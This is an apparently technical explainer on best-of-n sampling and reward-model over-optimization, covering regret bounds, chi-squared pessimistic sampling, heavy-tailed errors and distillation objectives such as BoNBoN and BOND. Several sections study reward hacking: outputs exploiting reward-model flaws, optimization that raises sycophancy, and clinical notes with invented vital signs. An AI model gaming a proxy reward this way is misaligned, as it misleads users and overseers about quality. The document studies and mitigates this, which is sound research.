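The bounds on how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy still hold, because they don't depend on what the reward measures. KL(π_n‖π_ref) is at most log n − (n−1)/n, and no response becomes more than n times as likely, even if the reward model gives terrible responses the highest scores. The optimality results hold only for the reward being optimized. With a flawed reward model, best-of-n's near-optimal win rate and the tilted policy's highest expected reward are results about the proxy reward, and the true reward can fall while the proxy reward rises.

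Guarantees about true reward also depend on the reward model's error on reference responses and on how much probability π_ref already gives to good responses.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Suppose 1% of reference responses exploit a flaw in the reward model. Their true reward is 0, but they get the highest proxy reward, 1. The proxy is exactly right for all other responses, whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects an exploiting response whenever it draws one, so its expected true reward is 0.99^n · n/(n+1).

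| n | Chance of returning a flawed response | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 64 | 0.474 | 0.992 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.996 | 0.362 |

Early draws mostly help by finding better ordinary responses. After about ten draws, further draws improve these little and mainly add a chance of finding a flawed response. From n = 69, best-of-n does worse than a single draw from π_ref. The best n is roughly one over the square root of the fraction of responses that are flawed, so making flawed responses a hundred times rarer makes the best n about ten times larger.

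The tilted policy for the proxy reward behaves similarly as β shrinks. Its true reward peaks at 0.818 near 1/β = 11 and falls to 0.493 at 1/β = 100.

### Regret, error and coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives general bounds for this trade-off. It defines a method's regret as the expected true reward of some better policy π* minus that of the method. The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on responses from π_ref. In the example, ε = √0.01 = 0.1.

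A small ε says little about the responses that best-of-n returns, because selection changes which responses matter. The density-ratio cap limits the damage. If w is the density ratio of best-of-n, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|expected proxy reward − expected true reward| ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[w²]) · ε ≤ √n · ε.

The second step holds because the average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π_n, which is at most n. At n = 10, the bound in the example is 0.316 and the actual difference is 0.096.

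A larger n is still useful for finding responses as good as those of π*. How large it must be depends on coverage, which the paper measures in two ways. Average coverage, C = E_{π*}[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], is the density ratio of π* to π_ref, averaged over responses from π*. Uniform coverage, C_∞, is the largest value of that ratio. For both, a smaller number means π_ref covers the responses of π* better. For a tilted policy with normal rewards, C is finite but C_∞ is infinite.

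If only C is known, Markov's inequality says that at most a share C/n of the responses of π* have density ratios above n, which is more than n draws can reproduce. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the resulting bound is

regret ≲ C log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls with n and the second rises. Balancing them gives n of order (C log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3) and a regret of order (C ε² log(1/ε))^(1/3).

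Uniform coverage gives a much better first term, exp(−n/C_∞), because n draws can then simulate π* with an exponentially small chance of failure. Choosing n of order C_∞ log(1/ε) reduces the regret to about ε√(C_∞ log(1/ε)). No algorithm can improve much on this dependence on ε, because the paper proves that every method has regret of at least ¼·√C·ε on some problems.

With average coverage alone, making the reward model a thousand times more accurate therefore lowers the bound on best-of-n's regret only about a hundredfold, compared with about a thousandfold under uniform coverage, ignoring logarithms. No choice of n improves this slower rate in general, because for every n the paper constructs a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty is that n has to be large to find good responses but small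 to avoid the reward model's errors.

When rewards are pass/fail and π* draws only correct responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, each correct response has density ratio 1/p, where p is the reference policy's pass rate. Both coverage measures then equal 1/p, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

The proposed remedy separates the two jobs. A parameter β controls how far the policy moves, and the number of draws N controls only how accurately the procedure samples from it. The policy maximizes

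E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π‖π_ref),

where r̂ is the proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz step explains the choice of penalty. A policy's exposure to reward errors depends on its average squared density ratio under π_ref, which is 1 + χ². KL divergence can stay small while this average is huge. The paper accordingly notes that the ordinary tilted policy can miss the optimal regret whatever β is.

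The solution weights responses linearly above a cut-off λ:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For rewards between 0 and 1, no density ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β, whereas the tilted policy's largest ratio can grow exponentially in 1/β.

The paper calls its sampler InferenceTimePessimism, after the principle in reinforcement learning of being cautious where a reward estimate is uncertain. With R_max as the highest possible reward, the steps are:

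1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ for which max(0, r̂ − λ)/β averages 1 over the batch.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, accepting each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ).
4. If N responses in a row fail, return one more draw without testing it.

Suppose the first batch has scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with β = 0.1 and R_max = 1. The scores above λ must exceed it by a total of 0.4, which gives λ = 0.65. In the second stage, a response scoring 0.9 passes with probability 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71, one scoring 0.8 passes with probability 0.43, and one scoring below 0.65 never passes.

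With β of order ε/√C, the regret is of order √C·ε, which matches the lower bound and relies only on average coverage. This needs order √C/ε draws, while best-of-n needs order ε^(−2/3) draws to minimize its own regret, which is still higher. The paper proves that on some problems, any method that achieves the best rate needs at least order 1/ε draws.

In the example with 1% flawed responses, the best setting is β ≈ 0.028, at which the sampler has a true reward of 0.849 and accepts about one draw in eight. If N increased to a million, the sampler's true reward would still be 0.849, while best-of-n would return only flawed responses. A badly chosen β still does harm, since about 73% of the sampler's responses are flawed at β = 0.0001. The true reward can also decline somewhat as N grows without violating the guarantee, if the sampler starts out above its guaranteed level.

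### What the experiments found

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tests both methods on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college maths and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. True reward is whether the final answer is correct. For each prompt, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsamples from them. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, for best-of-8,192 and for the pessimistic sampler with the best β tried. Reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

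| Base model and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B, best-of-n | −4.4 | 11.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, pessimistic | 5.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-n | −12.1 | 22.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, pessimistic | 4.2 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 53.2 |

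With the weakest reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 draws makes all three models less accurate than a single draw, and the pessimistic sampler prevents this loss. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n matches or beats the pessimistic sampler, and its lead for Mistral-7B is far larger than the standard errors of about 1.8 points. On MATH, Mistral-7B with the weakest reward model loses 20% of its accuracy under best-of-n and gains 10% under the pessimistic sampler.

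The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler because its β is tuned, while the n in best-of-n is not. The paper reports that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well, which fits the theory, since all these tasks have pass/fail rewards. The experiments therefore show that pessimism protects against the effects of using too many draws, but they do not test the advantage the theory predicts when C_∞ is much larger than C.

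### Win rate as the measure of true quality

Best-of-n does better in theory when true quality is measured by win rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures the reward model's error by δ, the probability that the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two random responses from the reference model is better (a tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement). Unlike mean-squared error, δ doesn't change when the proxy is rescaled.

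With constants left out, best-of-n then has a win-rate regret of at most

n · δ · log(1/δ) + E_M(π*‖π_ref), with M = n/log(1/δ).

The last term is the total amount by which π*(y) exceeds M·π_ref(y), which is the part of π* that M draws cannot reproduce. The paper proves that no selection method can improve on the best trade-off between Mδ and E_M by more than a constant factor. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even without uniform coverage. The examples where expected reward suffers rely on rare responses with very high true reward, and missing those responses lowers the win rate only slightly.

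True win rate can still fall if n is too large. To fix this, the paper proposes drawing N responses and returning one at random from the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest proxy reward, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. As N grows, this method approaches threshold sampling with a threshold that only the top 1/M of reference responses reach. The method's regret is at most of order E_M + Mδ + 1/N, so extra draws never weaken the guarantee. For any chosen factor, the paper also gives problems on which the chi-squared sampler's win-rate regret is larger than this method's by that factor, even with the best β.

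In the example with flawed responses, threshold sampling with M = 7 gives a true reward of 0.868, higher than any other method reaches. It has an advantage here because the flawed responses always get a policy's largest density ratio, and threshold sampling gains the most reward for a given limit on that ratio. An error spread over the middle of the reward range would not give it this advantage. M needs tuning, as n does, and the authors expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n is not a concern.

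### When softer selection helps

Soft best-of-n picks among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/β), so it also has a parameter, β, that can be set separately from n. With β fixed, more draws bring it closer to the tilted policy for the proxy reward, so in the example it can stay near 0.818 at 1/β = 11 instead of falling to zero.

Aminian and colleagues bound its regret against the policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the bound is the sum of three terms:

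- √ε_β · (√C_proxy + √C_true)
- 2R_max · √(½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n))
- β log C_true

Here C_proxy is one over the total probability that π_ref gives to the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same quantity for the true reward. The error ε_β = β log E_{π_ref}[exp((r − r̂)²/β)] lies between the mean-squared error, which it approaches as β grows, and the largest squared error, which it approaches as β falls to zero.

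For ordinary best-of-n, the third term vanishes and the first uses the largest error anywhere. Smoothing therefore replaces a worst-case error with something nearer an average one, at a cost of β log C_true for not always choosing the top response. With unlimited draws, soft selection has the smaller bound if

β log C_true ≤ (√ε_max − √ε_β) · (√C_proxy + √C_true),

where ε_max is the largest squared error. (The paper's own version of this condition leaves out the square roots on the errors, which its bounds require.) If the reward model has no error, the right-hand side is zero and smoothing only adds a cost.

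This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that soft selection has the higher true reward. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. In the example at 1/β = 11, the term √ε_β · √C_proxy alone is 7.6, although the regret cannot exceed 1.

An experiment by Aminian and colleagues gives more direct support. They sampled from Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, on Attaq, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and used a language-model judge as the true reward. With Beaver 7B, the weaker of two reward models, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the fall. They did not see this decline with the stronger ArmoRM 8B.

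### Choosing n with some true scores

If someone can score a sample of responses with the true reward, they can estimate where it peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral of g(u) · n·u^(n−1), and its derivative with respect to n is zero when

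∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles, solves this equation numerically for n and rounds the result to a whole number. In the example with flawed responses, the solution is 9.49, so n is 9. The same approach sets the temperature of soft best-of-n or the average number of draws in best-of-Poisson.

True reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, so the theorem the method relies on, which allows at most one for any bounded true reward, is false as stated. Suppose the 1% of responses that are flawed get a large proxy bonus regardless of quality, and their true rewards are also uniform between 0 and 1 instead of all being bad. The true reward of best-of-n then rises to 0.878 at n = 15, falls to 0.700 near n = 175, and rises again to 0.900 at n = 1,000. The second rise happens because large batches contain many flawed responses,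 and best-of-n picks the best of them.

Integrating the derivative by parts shows what the theorem needs. It becomes

∫₀¹ g′(u) · u^n · (−log u) du,

in which a larger n shifts the weight towards the top quantiles. If g changes direction only once, the integral changes sign at most once, and the theorem holds for best-of-n. If g changes direction more often, the equation can have several solutions, and a root-finder might return the n with the lowest true reward. A safer use of the same scores is to estimate the true reward at every n from one batch, as OpenAI's estimator does, and pick the highest.

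The paper tested the method on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. It used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. The proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by that model. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and tuning n found the peak. In others, the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. In a separate synthetic test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50.

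A single tuned n is a compromise across prompts, because the reward model may be reliable for some and useless for others. True scores on one set of prompts can't be used to find the n that would give the highest true score on new prompts.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as true reward plus error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. They also show that when the error is light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward.

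Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an error, which are independent standard normal variables. The tilted policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Best-of-16 gains 2.50 in proxy reward and 1.25 in true reward. These gains depend on the error being independent of the true reward. In the earlier example, every error is at most 1, the lightest possible tail, but true reward falls to zero because the errors occur on bad responses.

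Suppose the proxy has a tail of exp(−√t), the heavy-tailed case in which 0.01 nats of KL divergence can add 100 to the average proxy reward. If the true reward is still normal with standard deviation 1, Mroueh's square-root bound applies to it whatever the proxy is, so its average can rise or fall by at most √(2 · 0.01) ≈ 0.14. Nearly all of a 100-point gain in proxy reward would therefore be error. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a rise in proxy reward reflects a rise in true reward, but it does limit how far a light-tailed true reward can fall.

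Best-of-n has a similar weakness at large n. If independent errors follow a power law, the gap between the largest and second-largest error in a batch grows with n until it outweighs any difference in quality. The winner is then the draw with the largest error, so its expected true reward returns to the reference average. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward might have heavy tails.

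### Equal KL does not mean equal over-optimization

In their early experiments, Gao and colleagues also tracked true reward, as scored by the large reward model that replaced human labellers. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in true reward with two curves:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Trained policies needed more divergence both to improve and to over-optimize, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be far past the peak for the other. At a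 given divergence, adding a KL penalty to training raised the proxy reward but did not measurably increase the true reward.

These fits describe particular training runs, so they don't show how the exact tilted policy would behave. The shape of the distributions is a better guide to that. With normal rewards, the tilted policy returns extremely high-scoring responses far more often than best-of-16 does at the same divergence. If the reward model is wrong mainly about such responses, those errors degrade the tilted policy's output far more than best-of-16's.

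### Correcting the reward model before optimizing

Reward errors that ruin an optimized policy can be hard to find in ordinary samples. In the example, there is a 60% chance that 50 random reference responses include no flawed ones, but 47% of best-of-64's outputs are flawed. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to post-train on a surrogate* which responses experts should label to correct a reward model before tilting the policy towards it.

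They measure the loss from using a corrected reward r̂ by how far its tilted policy falls below the maximum of the KL-regularized objective for the true reward r. By the identity for that objective, the loss is exactly β times the KL divergence of the r̂-tilted policy from the r-tilted one. Their bound on it is

(1/(2β)) · K · Var_ρ(r − r̂),

where ρ is the distribution that supplies the responses for labelling. K is the largest density ratio, relative to ρ, of any policy tilted by a mixture of the two rewards. As with regret for best-of-n, the loss depends on error multiplied by coverage, but here one can choose ρ to improve the coverage.

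If the true and corrected rewards both lie within a set distance of the current reward model, the envelope distribution minimizes the worst-case K. Its probabilities are each response's highest probability under any policy tilted by a reward in that range, rescaled to add up to one. One can sample from it by drawing from the policy tilted by the current reward model and accepting less likely responses more often. The assumption about distance usually can't be checked.

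In a test of sycophancy, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and a judge model rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after tilting towards the judge at 1/β = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The model could give only two possible answers to each question, so the researchers could compute the tilted policy exactly.

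A second test, on writing clinical notes, used ordinary training with DPO. The original judge gave high scores to notes with invented vital signs. The researchers wrote two revisions of its instructions, one using eight labelled notes from the base model and the other using eight from the envelope. After training with the base-model revision, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% for the envelope revision and 1.6% before training. A language model, not physicians, supplied the reference judgements, so the result shows only that the method removed errors this model could detect.

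## Which training objectives have the best-of-n policy as their solution?

The best-of-n policy exactly maximizes two standard objectives, the likelihood of best-of-n winners and the KL-regularized objective with the log quantile as its reward. Training a model on either one can make it reproduce best-of-n's output distribution in a single draw, which is called distillation. Gui and colleagues proposed a third objective, a contrastive loss that compares the best and worst of n responses. This loss matches best-of-n only on average, and its exact minimizer is a different policy.

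Distillation saves draws only after an initial round of sampling and training. Gui and colleagues had 14,764 prompts for their summarization experiments, so sampling eight responses to each takes about 118,000 draws. A distilled model uses seven fewer draws per request than best-of-8, so it makes up for the initial draws after about 17,000 requests, not counting the compute used for training.

### Training on the winners

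The simplest method runs best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, maximizing E_{π_n}[log π(y)]. The forward KL divergence is

KL(π_n‖π) = E_{π_n}[log π_n(y)] − E_{π_n}[log π(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the likelihood of the winners minimizes the forward KL, which is zero only when π = π_n.

In 2023, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and Meta's Llama 2 project both fine-tuned models on best-of-n outputs in repeated rounds, according to *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. When each round samples from the updated model, the target policy moves further from the original π_ref.

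The method needs a lot of data because the signal is small. For best-of-8, perfect training raises the average log-likelihood of new winners by only KL(π_8‖π_ref) = 1.204 nats per response. The log-likelihood of a response several dozen tokens long can easily vary by more than that between winners.

Training on winners also discards the information in the other n − 1 responses. Suppose the frequency of some feature, such as politeness, rises slightly and linearly with the reward quantile. Best-of-8 winners have an average quantile of 8/9, which is 0.39 above the reference average. Comparing each winner with the worst response from the same batch doubles the average difference in quantile but increases the noise only by a factor of √2, so it measures the relationship equally well with half as many prompts. Using all eight responses, weighted by rank, needs only 29% as many prompts as using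 winners alone.

In experiments, Gui and colleagues found that training on best-of-n winners improved only marginally on the reference model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* tried the method with n from 10 to 600 and found that the models moved too far from the reference for the reward they gained.

Fine-tuning on correct answers is the closest equivalent for pass/fail rewards. Its target is π_ref restricted to correct responses, which is the distribution best-of-n approaches as n grows. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on LeetCode programming problems. Its average test-case pass rate fell from 20.9% to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%.

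*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison between supervised training and GRPO, using synthetic counting problems and Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The supervised method sampled 192 responses per prompt once from the base model and trained on the correct ones. GRPO used the same prompts and answer checker, with no KL penalty, and also learned from failed responses. The base model's accuracy on test problems was 67.3%. Supervised training reached 65.9% to 69.6%, depending on the set of prompts, and GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher for each set. Chaudhry tuned the supervised method with 27 runs and did not tune GRPO, so poor tuning of the supervised method is unlikely to explain the gap.

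Keeping every correct response also skews the training data towards easy prompts. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of the 7,961 training responses came from hard prompts, whereas best-of-n would contribute one winner per prompt. Three rounds of resampling from the updated model recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on one set of prompts.

Some of the evidence is positive. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT matched or outperformed PPO and iterative DPO on reasoning tasks. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), training Gemma 2B on best-of-16 winners improved its best-of-n accuracy on MATH. The forward KL has the best-of-n policy as its solution, but how close training gets to it seems to depend heavily on the task and on whether the samples are fresh.

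### A contrastive loss without a free constant

Gui and colleagues use the worst response in each batch as well as the best. Under best-of-n with continuous rewards, the log density ratio of a response at quantile u is log n + (n−1) log u. The difference between the log ratios of the best and worst responses is therefore

(n−1) · (log U_best − log U_worst).

To find its average, note that −log U follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 when U is uniform. The smallest of n such variables averages 1/n and belongs to the best response. The largest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and belongs to the worst. Subtracting the two averages gives

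expected difference = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

IPO, one of the preference methods in the earlier comparisons, trains the difference between two responses' log ratios towards a constant 1/(2β), where the user chooses β. The new loss sets this constant equal to the expected difference:

E[(log(π(y_best)/π_ref(y_best)) − log(π(y_worst)/π_ref(y_worst)) − 1/(2β*))²].

The value of β* then follows from n, which leaves no regularization constant to tune.

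| n | Average log ratio of the best response | Average log ratio of the worst response | Expected difference | β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | −0.807 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.636 | −4.864 | 5.50 | 0.0909 |
| 8 | 1.204 | −16.946 | 18.15 | 0.0275 |
| 16 | 1.835 | −47.938 | 49.77 | 0.0100 |

Almost all of the difference at n = 8 comes from making the worst response less likely. Best-of-8 can't raise any response's log-probability by more than log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats.

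Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely. If the best response loses 5 nats of log-probability and the worst loses 23.15, the difference equals the target of 18.15, so the loss for that pair is zero. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the training data. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. Matrenok and colleagues describe the same problem in DPO and other methods that learn from pairs.

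BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues recommend, adds the two losses:

α · (negative log-likelihood of the winners) + (1−α) · (contrastive loss).

The first term penalizes any drop in the winners' probability, and the second uses the losers. α is set to 0.005 so that both terms contribute about equally to the total.

### What the contrastive loss actually minimizes

Best-of-n does not minimize the contrastive loss, although Gui and colleagues state that it minimizes both losses. Their theorem gives the average difference in log ratios under best-of-n, but the loss penalizes every pair whose difference isn't equal to that average. Under best-of-8, the log ratios of a best response at the 95th percentile and a worst response at the 10th differ by 15.8 nats, or by 31.9 if the worst response is at the 1st percentile instead.

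At n = 2, the exact minimizer is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(2u(y)). No policy with the same KL divergence has a higher win rate. The minimizer has a win rate of 0.657 and a loss of 1/3. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 0.667 and a loss of 1, the same loss as the reference policy.

The discrepancy is larger at n = 8. One policy treats all responses in the top half alike and makes those in the bottom half e^18.15 times less likely. The difference exactly matches its target unless all eight responses fall in the same half, which happens once in 128 batches. Its loss is about 2.6, compared with 74.1 for best-of-8, even though its win rate is only 0.75.

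The numerical minimizer is a similar policy with a smoother cut-off. It has a loss of about 1.9, a win rate of about 0.81 and a KL divergence of about 0.88 nats. Best-of-5 has a higher win rate (0.833) at a lower divergence (0.809 nats). With α = 0.005, the supervised term barely changes this result. Moving from this minimizer to best-of-8 would improve the supervised term by less than 0.002 and worsen the contrastive term by about 72.

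A trained model may not reach the exact minimizer of the loss, since training starts from π_ref and stops after a fixed number of steps. BoNBoN may therefore imitate best-of-n well in practice, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments, not from the theorem. The loss would have the best-of-n policy as its solution if each pair had its own target, (n−1)(log u_best − log u_worst), with the quantiles estimated from samples.

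### The BoNBoN experiments

Gui and colleagues tested their method on single-turn dialogue from Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset (106,754 training examples after filtering) and on Reddit summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset (92,831). They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b on the preferred responses in each dataset to make the reference model. They used an off-the-shelf reward model from the OpenAssistant project as ground truth to rank the samples, relabel the original preference pairs and determine the final win rates.

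Gui and colleagues trained DPO and IPO baselines at several values of β, using either the relabelled original pairs or the best and worst of eight fresh samples. They also trained a model on the winners alone.

On dialogue, the BoNBoN model with n = 8 had a win rate of around 85%, compared with the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. The baselines reached comparable win rates only with much longer responses. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this difference in length, so a plot of win rate against KL alone would make the baselines look better than they were.

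DPO and IPO did substantially better with the best and worst of eight samples than with the original pairs, which suggests that fresh samples from the model are valuable even when the model is weak. Gui and colleagues also tried β five times larger and five times smaller than β*, which gave either substantially lower win rates or larger changes in length.

The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the 85% win rate doesn't measure how people would judge the responses. Many distributions could produce a high win rate and a modest change in length, so these results don't establish that the model matches π_n as a whole.

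### Variational best-of-n

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* reverses the arguments of the KL divergence and minimizes KL(π‖π_n), the backward KL. This is the same as maximizing

E_π[log π_n(y)] + H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained policy. With continuous rewards, substituting π_n(y) = n·u(y)^(n−1)·π_ref(y) turns the objective into

log n + (n−1) E_π[log u(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

Apart from the constant log n, this is n − 1 times the earlier log-quantile objective, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimize it.

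For finite sets of responses, the paper uses the exact best-of-n probabilities. It also derives a simpler lower bound on the objective, in which F⁻(y) is again the probability that a reference draw scores strictly lower than y:

(n−1) E_π[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The bound holds because π_n(y) is at least F⁻(y)^(n−1)·π_ref(y). Models trained on the bound performed about as well as those trained on the full objective.

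The best-of-n policy minimizes both the forward and backward KL, but the two penalize imperfect policies differently. Suppose a model answers like best-of-8 90% of the time and like the reference model the other 10%. Its forward KL is 0.05 nats and its backward KL is 0.34 nats. The backward KL is higher because it averages over the model's own responses, including poor ones that best-of-8 would almost never return. The forward KL averages over the responses that best-of-8 returns, and the model gives these nearly the right probability. Sessa and colleagues combine both directions in a Jeffreys divergence and distil in repeated steps.

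Minimizing the backward KL requires samples from the model as it changes, which makes training more complicated than fitting a fixed set of winners. The paper uses PPO and proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, draw M responses from π_ref for each prompt and store their rewards.
2. During training, draw a response from the current model and score it.
3. Estimate its quantile as the share of the M stored rewards that are lower.
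4. Update the model using the log of that share as the reward signal, multiplied by n − 1.

In this objective, n is only a parameter, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no extra samples, whereas training on the best of n samples would require ten times as many.

### How accurate must the quantile be?

The log of the estimated share is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, and it is minus infinity if none of the stored responses scores lower. The error shrinks with more samples. The paper compared estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two estimated distributions. The test found a difference for 0.06% of 5,000 prompts with M = 200 samples and for none with M = 250.

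The test provides only limited reassurance. It flagged just 6.14% of prompts with M = 5, which suggests that it misses many errors in small samples. It also doesn't focus on the top quantiles, where accuracy matters most when n is large. With n = 100 and M = 200, a third of true best-of-100 winners would outscore all 200 stored responses, so the raw estimate would assign them all a quantile of 1. For summarization, the paper fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. This gives the reward some slope in this region, but the slope depends on the shape of the curve.

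Smaller values of n need less precision. In the paper's experiments, M = 32 gave competitive results at n = 10. Preprocessing took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU, and training then took as long as ordinary PPO.

### Comparing the methods

The paper's first task was to make GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews, write positive reviews. The reward was a classifier's probability that a review was positive. The researchers trained about 32 models with each method, varying n or β, and identified the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. They did the same with win rate in place of reward.

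| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the original reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than any of the trained models. The percentages count how many models reached the front but don't measure how far behind the others were, and they depend on which settings the researchers tried. Still, BoNBoN did much worse here than in its original experiments, although the researchers followed the recommendation to give its two losses equal weight.

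The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. One reward model trained the policies and a larger one evaluated them, so the results are less circular than those of the BoNBoN experiments. Variational best-of-n had clearly higher win rates than ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and about the same at 0.75 and 1. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only at the two lower temperatures, and at higher temperatures their average rewards were close to or below the reference model's. Low temperatures favour a model's most likely responses, so BoNBoN seems to have made some good responses very likely without reproducing the rest of the best-of-n distribution.

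The paper compared variational best-of-n at n = 100 with PPO at β = 0.05 and called these values equivalent, but its own relation, n = 1/β + 1, gives n = 21 for that β. Even matching values would not guarantee equal KL divergence, because β affects log quantiles and raw rewards differently. The summarization results show win rate and reward by temperature rather than by KL, so part of variational best-of-n's advantage may come from moving further from the reference model.

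### Regression on the log quantile

A policy can also learn the best-of-n density ratio directly. For any reward, the tilted policy satisfies

log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z,

so one can train a model to match the right-hand side with a squared loss on individual responses. Estimating Z is usually the obstacle. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with standard normal rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonably precise estimate would take about 10^40 samples. With a reward that depends only on the quantile, Z is a simple integral. For the log quantile and β = 1/(n−1), it is 1/n, which gives the loss

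E[(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log n − (n−1) log u(y))²].

Best-of-n has zero loss, and no other policy does if the training data cover every response π_ref can produce. The training responses can come from any source, including an existing dataset. Unlike the contrastive loss, this loss sets a separate target for each response, so lowering the probability of both the best and the worst response doesn't minimize it.

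In preliminary experiments, however, Matrenok and colleagues found that the log quantile performed slightly worse than the plain quantile u, which they adopted. One possible reason is that the squared loss gives too much weight to poor responses. At n = 8, the target is 2.08 for the best possible response, −2.8 for a median one and −30.2 for one at the 1st percentile.

The plain quantile leads to the policy with the best win rate for its KL divergence, and this policy is very close to best-of-n. On the LeetCode problems, this version achieved an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO. In chat experiments, the best results came from β = 0.003 and training responses written by a stronger model. That β corresponds to best-of-334, but Matrenok and colleagues used only one reference response per prompt, so each estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. A model trained this way may perform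 well, but the training signal is too coarse for it to match best-of-334 closely.

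## How does the BOND algorithm distil best-of-n into a model?

BOND (best-of-n distillation), from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines supervised training on best-of-n winners with reinforcement learning on estimated reward quantiles. It repeats this in rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. Ten rounds of best-of-2 distillation correspond to best-of-1,024, although each round draws only a few responses per prompt.

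### Estimating the quantile

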